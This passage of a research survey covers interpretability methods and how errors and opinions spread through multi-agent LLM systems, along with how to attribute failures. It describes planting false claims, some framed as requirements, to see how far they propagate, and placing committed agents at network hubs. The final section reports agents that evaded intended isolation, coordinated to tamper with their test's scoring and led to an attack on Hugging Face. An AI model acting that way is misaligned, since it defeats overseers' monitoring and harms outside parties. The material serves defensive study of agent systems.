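Braun and colleagues also drew attribution graphs with parts as nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched twice for the parts that mattered for this prediction, once with damaging combinations included in the search and once without.

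| Search | Parts found | Other parts removed | Other parts at random strengths | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without damaging combinations | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With damaging combinations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part graph is easy to follow. One route carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and another starts from the verb and favours a pronoun. The six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost", and they would be an excellent result by most of the tests that researchers apply to circuits. But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and some combinations of the remaining parts eliminate the prediction. Braun and colleagues say the small graph leaves out the parts that suppress other answers, and they believe the same problem affects much of the research on circuits.

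The labels on the six parts may still be correct. The damaging combinations never occur when the model runs normally, and removing a single part on the gender route from the full model changed its top answer to "his". The graph explains reasonably well where "her" comes from, but it explains poorly why the model doesn't produce another answer.

As a proof of concept, the researchers also used what they had learned about the parts to edit the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emoticons. Such an edit is a more practical test than a graph because it requires knowing which weights to change and what the change will do.

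Braun and colleagues aren't confident that they chose the best measure of simplicity. They also note that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for a correct decomposition, and that the edges in their graphs may hold only for one input because they come from gradients. They didn't try to understand the 150-part graph completely, and its score of 0.443 shows that even this graph is missing something. One part on the gender route also responds to scientific text, so the parts don't always have a single role.

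### Writing the weights by hand

Another option is to set a network's weights directly instead of training it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, November 2026), a language model sets every weight of a small transformer in code. A fixed program measures the transformer's accuracy, and the language model revises the weights, usually 30 to 50 times. The rules forbid any training, and a separate language model checks for violations.

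With Claude Opus 5.5 as the programmer, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The smallest perfect transformers had a median of 166 parameters. Most used well-known algorithms. To find the greatest common divisor of $A$ and $B$, for example, one repeatedly replaces the pair with $(|A - B|, \min(A, B))$, so 12 and 18 become 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6. ReLU neurons can do this exactly, because

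$$|A - B| = \text{ReLU}(A - B) + \text{ReLU}(B - A), \qquad \min(A, B) = A - \text{ReLU}(A - B)$$

Whoever wrote such a network knows the role of every connection. To test whether the networks were also easy to explain, Mehta and colleagues had Claude describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a new session rebuild it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were perfectly accurate, but this is weak evidence, because Claude can solve these tasks without a description. Size is more informative, because the rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while networks built without a description had 2,043 times as many.

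Language tasks were much harder. The hand-written transformers scored well above the simplest baseline on three of four tasks but failed at the fourth, recognizing paraphrases. The best one for judging whether a review is positive looks for 1,515 word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a word like "not". People can understand these rules, but they are crude. Nobody knows how to write down the rules that a large language model has learned. For now, hand-written networks are more useful as test cases because their mechanisms are known, though they are probably unrealistically tidy, like the compiled networks that Tracr produces.

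### From small models to large ones

Gao and colleagues say it will be infeasible to train the most capable models with sparse weights. They hope to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and find patterns in them that also occur in dense models. Their best evidence that the two kinds of model share patterns is that dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, but two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

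A more direct approach is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues added "bridges", small learned maps that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. In a four-layer sparse model, they changed a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that predicts colons had a weaker effect. These are only two hand-picked channels, and the bridges' training rewarded the two models for matching. The researchers suggest using the method on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take less work than explaining a whole model.

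Parameter decomposition doesn't need such a bridge because it describes the dense model's own weights, but it is hard to scale. With 205 active parts per token, a text of 512 tokens uses parts about 105,000 times, even in a model far smaller than any commercial model. Large models also have many more layers in which effects can cancel or accumulate, and we can't tell from the four-layer experiment whether the adversarial test would still be useful there.

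Ordinary dense networks may also need less rewriting than researchers have assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. This is consistent with the result that almost no single weight in Pythia-70M had a reliable explanation, because a neuron can have a clear role that depends on thousands of small weights. But a sparse circuit for one task doesn't explain everything its neurons do. Gao and colleagues also allow that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, neither sparse training nor a better decomposition would make the models' wiring easy to follow.

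## Roles and risks of agents in multi-agent systems

The connections between agents are much easier to understand than those inside a model, because a person usually designs them. A developer might specify that a planner sends messages to a coder, the coder sends messages to a reviewer, and no other messages are allowed. Researchers have tried to work out from such plans which agents' mistakes could do the most damage. They also try to find out which agent was responsible after a failure.

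### Placing an error at a chosen agent

The most direct way to measure an agent's influence is to give it an error and see how far the error spreads. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, did this in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They added a plausible but outdated notice about a data source to one agent's instructions, then counted the agents whose output repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that explicitly rejected it. When they gave the notice to the agent that starts the work, it spread to every agent in five of the frameworks and to an average of 89% of agents in the sixth. Some of these systems included a reviewer to check the others' work.

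Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, ran in a star layout, in which three workers communicate only through a manager. In both, the researchers compared an error that starts at the manager with one that starts at a worker.

| Framework | Infection rate, error starts at manager | Infection rate, error starts at worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

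### A linear model of cascades

Xie and colleagues explain the difference with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the error in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1 - \prod_j \big(1 - \beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads what agent $j$ writes and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the chance that one message containing the error convinces its reader, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the error. If $\beta$ is 0.3, an agent that reads two infected agents adopts the error with a probability of $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$.

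While few agents hold the error, the equation is nearly linear:

$$s(t+1) \approx \big[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\big]\, s(t)$$

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $A$ stretches it most along the principal eigenvector of $A$, the one with the largest eigenvalue, $\rho(A)$. The error therefore spreads at first if $\beta\rho(A)$ exceeds $\delta$. Xie and colleagues rank agents by their entries in this eigenvector because an error planted at an agent with a larger entry contributes more to the fastest-growing pattern.

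In a system where a manager exchanges messages with each of four workers, multiplying by $A$ gives the manager the sum of the workers' values and gives each worker the manager's value. The principal eigenvector has an entry of 0.71 for the manager and 0.35 for each worker, and its eigenvalue is 2, since $4 \times 0.35 \approx 2 \times 0.71$ and $0.71 \approx 2 \times 0.35$. If $\beta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error grows by a factor that approaches $0.9 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.5$ per round. If the manager starts with an infection probability of 0.1, the expected number of infected agents is 0.21 after one round and 0.33 after two. If a worker starts with that probability instead, the expected number is 0.12 after one round and 0.17 after two. Over further rounds, the ratio of the two expected numbers approaches 2, the ratio of the eigenvector entries.

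### How much of the gap comes from position?

The model ranks the manager above the workers, which matches the experiment, but it doesn't explain the size of the gap. With three workers, as in the two frameworks, the eigenvector entries differ by a factor of only 1.7. The measured infection rates differed by factors of 6 and 10.

The full equation makes the mismatch worse. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a five-agent star that passed around a meaningless codeword, they found $\beta = 0.67$ and $\delta = 0$. With those values, a worker's error would reach the manager within three rounds with at least 96% probability, and the manager would then pass it to every other agent. In the experiment, workers' errors mostly did not spread.

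The most likely explanation is that workers are supposed to do what the manager tells them, while the manager is free to ignore them. In LangGraph, the manager also decides which worker acts next, so a worker with a false belief may never get a turn. This would help explain why the rate for workers is so low. If the rate is the share of agents infected at the end, the chosen worker itself often failed to adopt the error, since one infected agent out of four would already be 25%.

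The experiment therefore shows that errors in managers are dangerous, but not how much of the danger comes from the manager's position and how much from its authority. Researchers could test this by keeping the same links and telling the central agent only to relay messages.

The eigenvector ranking also fails when messages travel only one way. In a chain of five agents, every eigenvalue of $A$ is 0, so $\beta\rho(A)$ cannot exceed $\delta$ and the model predicts no early growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of agents in the chain that Xie and colleagues tested. The principal eigenvector of a chain, as they define $A$, has its only nonzero entry at the last agent, whose mistakes no other agent reads. For one-way links, the ranking should use the eigenvector of the transposed matrix, which ranks the first agent highest. In a star with two-way links, the two eigenvectors are the same, so the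 experiments on stars couldn't have revealed the problem.

Xie and colleagues report that their model closely fits the growth of infection in several kinds of network. But each fit adjusts two numbers to match four points on a curve for the whole group, so a good fit is little evidence for the ranking of individual agents. The fitted $\beta$ also ranged from 0.37 in a fully connected group to 0.92 in the chain. If $\beta$ described only how easily an agent accepts a claim, it should have been about the same in every network.

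Other results in the same study suggest that the shape of the network often matters less than what the agents read and how the framework handles it. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it appeared in the final result. In LangGraph, the claim appeared in at most 12% of runs on any of three sets of tasks when it was stated plainly, but in every run when it was presented as a requirement for the agents. The same requirement wording succeeded in only 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI, although both frameworks connect four agents in a star.

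### Reachability and dilution

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) studied how opinions spread, rather than false claims. They asked agents questions about 56 human values, such as equality or social recognition, and had another language model score how strongly each answer endorsed the value, from 0 to 10. They then showed one agent extra answers that strongly favoured or rejected the value and measured how far the final answers moved. They divided this movement by the size of the change they were trying to induce and called the result system susceptibility.

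They compared the results with a simple prediction for an agent $v$:

$$\text{predicted spread} = \frac{\beta\,R(v)}{1 + \text{in-degree}(v)}$$

$R(v)$ is the share of the final agents that $v$ can reach through any sequence of messages, and the in-degree is the number of agents whose messages $v$ reads. $\beta$ is how many points an agent's answer moves when the average answer it reads moves by one point. The denominator accounts for dilution, since a few extreme answers should affect an agent less when it also reads many ordinary ones.

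Across 144 combinations of value, network and position, the prediction correlated with the measured spread at 0.34, which leaves about 88% of the variance unexplained. The correlation was 0.67 in a mesh, where agents are densely connected, 0.52 in a chain and −0.23 in a star. If the 144 measurements are spread evenly over the six kinds of network, each of these correlations comes from only 24 measurements, and one of −0.23 could easily arise by chance. The positive correlations also don't reflect position alone, because $\beta$ differs between values.

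Liu and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to interactions between the language models, though some of it may be noise. In a subset of 60 combinations, the final answers moved on average by only a tenth of the intended change, which is at most one point on the scale.

### Do the two scores conflict?

The two scores can rank the same agents in opposite orders. *ValueFlow* treats each turn as a separate node, so the result depends on who speaks first. The table compares the scores for a manager and four workers, with each agent counted as able to reach itself.

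| Agent | Eigenvector entry, two-way links | Reachability score, manager speaks first | Reachability score, workers speak first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.71 | $\beta$ | $0.2\beta$ |
| Each worker | 0.35 | $0.125\beta$ | $\beta$ |

If the manager gives instructions and the workers produce the final answers, both scores rank the manager first. If the workers report to a manager that writes the only final answer, the reachability score ranks the workers first, because the manager reads four reports and should be harder to sway.

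The scores also differ in their assumptions about how an agent responds to disagreement. Suppose an agent reads five messages, one of which contains an error. In the cascade model, the chance that it adopts the error is $\beta$, whatever the other four messages contain. In an averaging model, the erroneous message gets only a fifth of the weight. The cascade model seems more suitable for a fact that no other agent mentions, such as the address of a data source, and averaging for a question on which every agent already has a view.

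The measurements conflict much less than the scores do. Liu and colleagues also found that changes at central agents had larger effects than changes at the edge of the network. The negative correlation they found in a star network is evidence against their simple formula, not against the importance of the central agent. *ValueFlow* adds that an agent with many sources of information can be harder to influence. The experiments with managers couldn't detect this because Xie and colleagues put the error directly into the manager's instructions.

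An average over the final agents can also hide a serious effect on one of them. In the same 60 combinations, the most affected agent moved 2.4 times as far as the average agent, and in a quarter of them it moved by more than 30% of the intended change.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which a planner, a drafter and a reviser wrote opinion pieces. They told only the planner to hold a particular value, such as detachment from worldly concerns. On a scale from 1 to 7, endorsement of detachment was 7.00 in both the planner's outline and the draft, and 6.89 in the final piece. Without the instruction, it was 3.00 at all three stages. The drafter and reviser had been given a plan but no competing opinion that could have weakened the endorsement. Giving the instruction to the reviser instead would have helped show whether the planner's position gave it more influence.

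### More links or more exposure

An agent with many links is dangerous partly because more agents read its output. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that this depends on whether adding a reader weakens the agent's influence on its other readers.

If every link transmits errors at the same rate, adding links makes early spread more likely. But if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence $b$ equally among its readers, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of influences between agents is $b$ for any network in which every agent has a reader. The density of the network then doesn't affect whether an error starts to multiply.

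Under the same assumption, the manager also loses its advantage in the linear model. A manager with four workers passes $b/4$ to each, for a total of $b$, and a worker passes all of its $b$ to the manager, so the expected number of infected agents grows by the same factor wherever the error starts. The manager's large eigenvector entry therefore comes from assuming that it can influence each of four workers as strongly as it could influence a single one. That is reasonable if the manager sends every worker the same full message, but less so if it gives each a short, separate task.

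Niu and colleagues tested the case where every link has equal influence, using six copies of the language model Grok 4.3. A false claim convinced an average of 0.67 of the first agent's neighbours when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five, which is one third of the neighbours in every case. This result is almost simple arithmetic, because two of the six agents always had private information less reliable than the false claim, the prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model followed the more reliable source every time.

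Removing links has a drawback, since agents also use them to correct one another. Niu and colleagues consider a group of 32 agents, each independently right 65% of the time. Each agent takes a majority vote of itself and its neighbours, and it needs 16 neighbours to be right at least 90% of the time. If errors spread easily enough, a network with that many links per agent can't prevent an error from multiplying. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit of a vote is probably smaller than in this calculation.

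### Hubs in large populations

The advantage of hubs is clearer in much larger groups. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents playing the naming game. In each interaction, two connected agents try to say the same word without consulting each other. Each agent remembers the outcomes of its last five interactions. They started with a population that had settled on one word, then replaced some agents with ones that always said another. They looked for the smallest share of these committed agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs.

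| Where the committed agents are | Median share needed, very unequal numbers of links | Median share needed, similar numbers of links |
|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| At random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| At agents with few links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Targeting hubs in the more unequal network took about a sixth as many agents as targeting agents at random. The order was the same for all four language models. Unlike the managers in the other experiment, these hubs have no authority, so the difference must come from their position in the network.

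Passaro and colleagues also looked at why hubs matter while a population is still forming a convention. Each interaction starts from a randomly chosen link, so the hubs in their analysis took part in about 12.6 times as many interactions as the agents with few links. As a null model, the researchers reshuffled all the links before every interaction but kept each agent's number of links the same. The reshuffling left the hubs' small lead in reaching agreement almost unchanged by the time most interactions were succeeding, so the lead came from how often hubs interacted rather than from whom they interacted with. The researchers didn't repeat this control for the committed agents, but their simulations suggest that counting interactions may identify the influential agents.

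The simulation drew each agent's choices from a table of its model's probability of choosing a word after every possible recent history. Using these tables instead of live language models made it practical to simulate far more agents. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the population's preferred word depended heavily on the model. When they were placed at random in a fully connected population, the median was 17% of agents for GPT-4o and 44% for QwQ-32B. Some conventions among Llama-based agents collapsed without any committed agents. A map of the links is therefore not enough to determine how many agents it would take to change a group's behaviour.

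### Estimating risk before a run

If position and role both matter, a developer could try to combine them before any agent acts. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, trained a system called HalluProp to do this. It compares each agent's role description with the user's question to estimate $\pi_i$, the probability that agent $i$ would make a mistake on its own. It also estimates $t_{j \to i}$, the probability that a mistake would pass from agent $j$ to agent $i$, using the two roles and the agents' numbers of links. It then combines them:

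$$h_i = 1 - (1-\pi_i)\prod_j \big(1 - t_{j \to i}\,h_j\big)$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's total risk and the product covers the agents it reads. For example, an agent with a risk of 0.1 that reads one agent with a risk of 0.3, over a link with a probability of 0.5, has a total risk of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.235$. Because agents may read each other, the system repeats the calculation a few times.

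When a random agent that went on to answer wrongly was compared with a random agent that answered correctly, HalluProp gave the first a higher risk 84.6% of the time across four language models and three sets of questions. With GPT-3.5-turbo, this figure fell from 84.8% to 72.1% when the researchers left out the numbers of links, and to 66.9% when they left out the spread of mistakes entirely. These results are some of the better evidence that an agent's connections predict something its job description doesn't.

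The task was easier than it might be in practice, because the researchers deliberately gave some agents vague or misleading roles, which the system could learn to recognize. The agent it ranked highest made a mistake in 84% of runs, but a randomly chosen agent would often have made one too. The other reported figures imply that about three agents per run made mistakes, in groups that probably had three to seven members.

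Lin and colleagues also used the ranking to choose which agent to intervene on. Preventing the riskiest agent from sending messages gave an average accuracy of 63.6%, and rewriting its role to make it more cautious gave 67.6%. They didn't compare this with rewriting the role of a random agent, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from choosing the riskiest one.

Xie and colleagues used agents' positions in the network to decide whose claims to check. Their defence splits messages into individual claims and blocks any that contradict established facts. It can also verify all uncertain claims, only those from hubs, or none. In LangGraph, when false claims were framed as requirements, the final result was free of the error in 58% of runs with no uncertain claims verified, 86% with only those from hubs verified, and 85% with all of them verified. But checking only the hubs used about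 as much text as checking every agent, so in a star-shaped network it may have meant checking nearly everything. In AutoGen, where every agent sees the whole conversation, checking hubs made no clear difference.

### Finding the agent behind a failed run

After a failure, investigators can use the log of what each agent wrote to look for the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting the agent's action at that step would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualified, the experts labelled the earliest.

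The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step by reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step.

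Identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the faulty step, partly because there are fewer candidates. If four agents take turns over 20 steps, a random guess would be right about the agent a quarter of the time and about the step one time in 20. But developers usually need the step, because a developer who knows only that the coder was at fault still doesn't know which of its messages to fix.

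A log lists steps in order, but the step before a mistake may be unrelated to it. Newer methods therefore try to reconstruct which steps depended on which. CHIEF, introduced in 2026, converts a log into a hierarchical causal graph, works backwards from the failure, and uses counterfactual questions to separate the original error from errors that agents passed on. Xie et al.'s defence can also process old logs. It records each claim as a node, with edges to the claims that support or contradict it, so an investigator can trace a false statement back to where it first appeared. Xie et al. describe this use but don't report how often it identifies the right agent.

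Such a graph is reliable only if its edges are correct. Xie and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether one claim follows from another. It was right on 71% of human-labelled examples, although it rarely classified a claim as supported when it wasn't. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, all the edges in a three-edge path would be correct only 36% of the time.

Even a graph that correctly linked every pair of matching claims would show only functional connectivity, because two agents can make the same mistake independently. To test whether one agent's mistake caused the other's, investigators would still have to correct the earlier message and rerun the later steps.

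### Does every failure have one decisive error?

The definition used in Who&When works well when one agent makes one mistake that nobody could be expected to catch, but less well when agents share responsibility, as two simple cases show.

| Case | Correct only A | Correct only B | Correct both | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes faulty code and B, the reviewer, approves it | success | success | success | A |
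| A and B each report the same wrong figure, and either report is enough to mislead the group | failure | failure | success | none |

In the faulty code example, either agent could have prevented the failure. The coder gets the label only because it acted first. A developer might reasonably prefer to fix the reviewer, because it would then also catch other mistakes. The example with two wrong reports has the same structure as the one with two heads that each supply the right answer. Correcting either report alone would not change the outcome, so no step meets the definition, even though both agents were wrong.

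Labeling the earliest decisive step as the cause of a failure may also make planners and managers look worse than they are. A better initial plan can sometimes rescue a run by avoiding the situation in which a later agent made its mistake, so the planner gets the blame even if its original plan was acceptable. Anyone who counts labels to find which roles cause most failures should check whether the roles with the most labels simply tend to act first.

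Language models can respond differently when rerun, so correcting a step may make success more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose a run succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts when investigators repeat it from step 5 unchanged, and in 7 of 10 when they correct that step. The correction helps, but calling step 5 "decisive" would overstate the result. Reporting how much each correction changes the success rate would avoid a yes-or-no answer, but would require many more runs. The labels in Who&When instead depend on experts' judgement of what would have happened if a step had been corrected.

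Some failures may not be attributable to any agent. Xie and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,600 logs that identified 14 kinds of failure, including flaws in system design. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes. If the instructions don't specify which agent should check a calculation, for example, the answer can be wrong even when every agent does its assigned job. An attribution method that must always name an agent will name one even when no agent is at fault.

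The benchmark is useful despite these objections, because a step whose correction would have made the run succeed is a good place to start looking for improvements, even if it isn't the only one. But the 14.2% figure measures agreement with one convention for assigning blame, and a method could disagree with the label and still find a real cause.

### Designed and actual channels

All the scores based on position assume that the researcher knows which agents can influence each other, but a system's design often leaves out some of these connections. For example, Xie and colleagues classify MetaGPT as a chain, but each of its agents can read several earlier documents, not just the latest. A chain of four agents has three links. If every agent can read everything written before its turn, there are six, and an error by the first agent can reach the last even if the two agents in between correct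 it in their own work. Shared files and memory can create similar links between agents that never address each other.

The largest known gap between design and practice occurred in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published an investigation of the incident with Redwood Research in August. According to Passaro and colleagues, the agents coordinated efforts to tamper with the scoring of their test, which led to a successful attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

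A diagram of that test would have shown 1,200 agents with no links between them. Every entry of $A$ would have been 0, so either score would have predicted that an error or a harmful plan would stay where it started. The calculations would have been correct, but only for the network in the diagram. To assess the real network, researchers have to record what agents read and write, including through shared resources, and compare this with what the design permits. Even then, if the records show no link between two agents, that is evidence of isolation only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected one.
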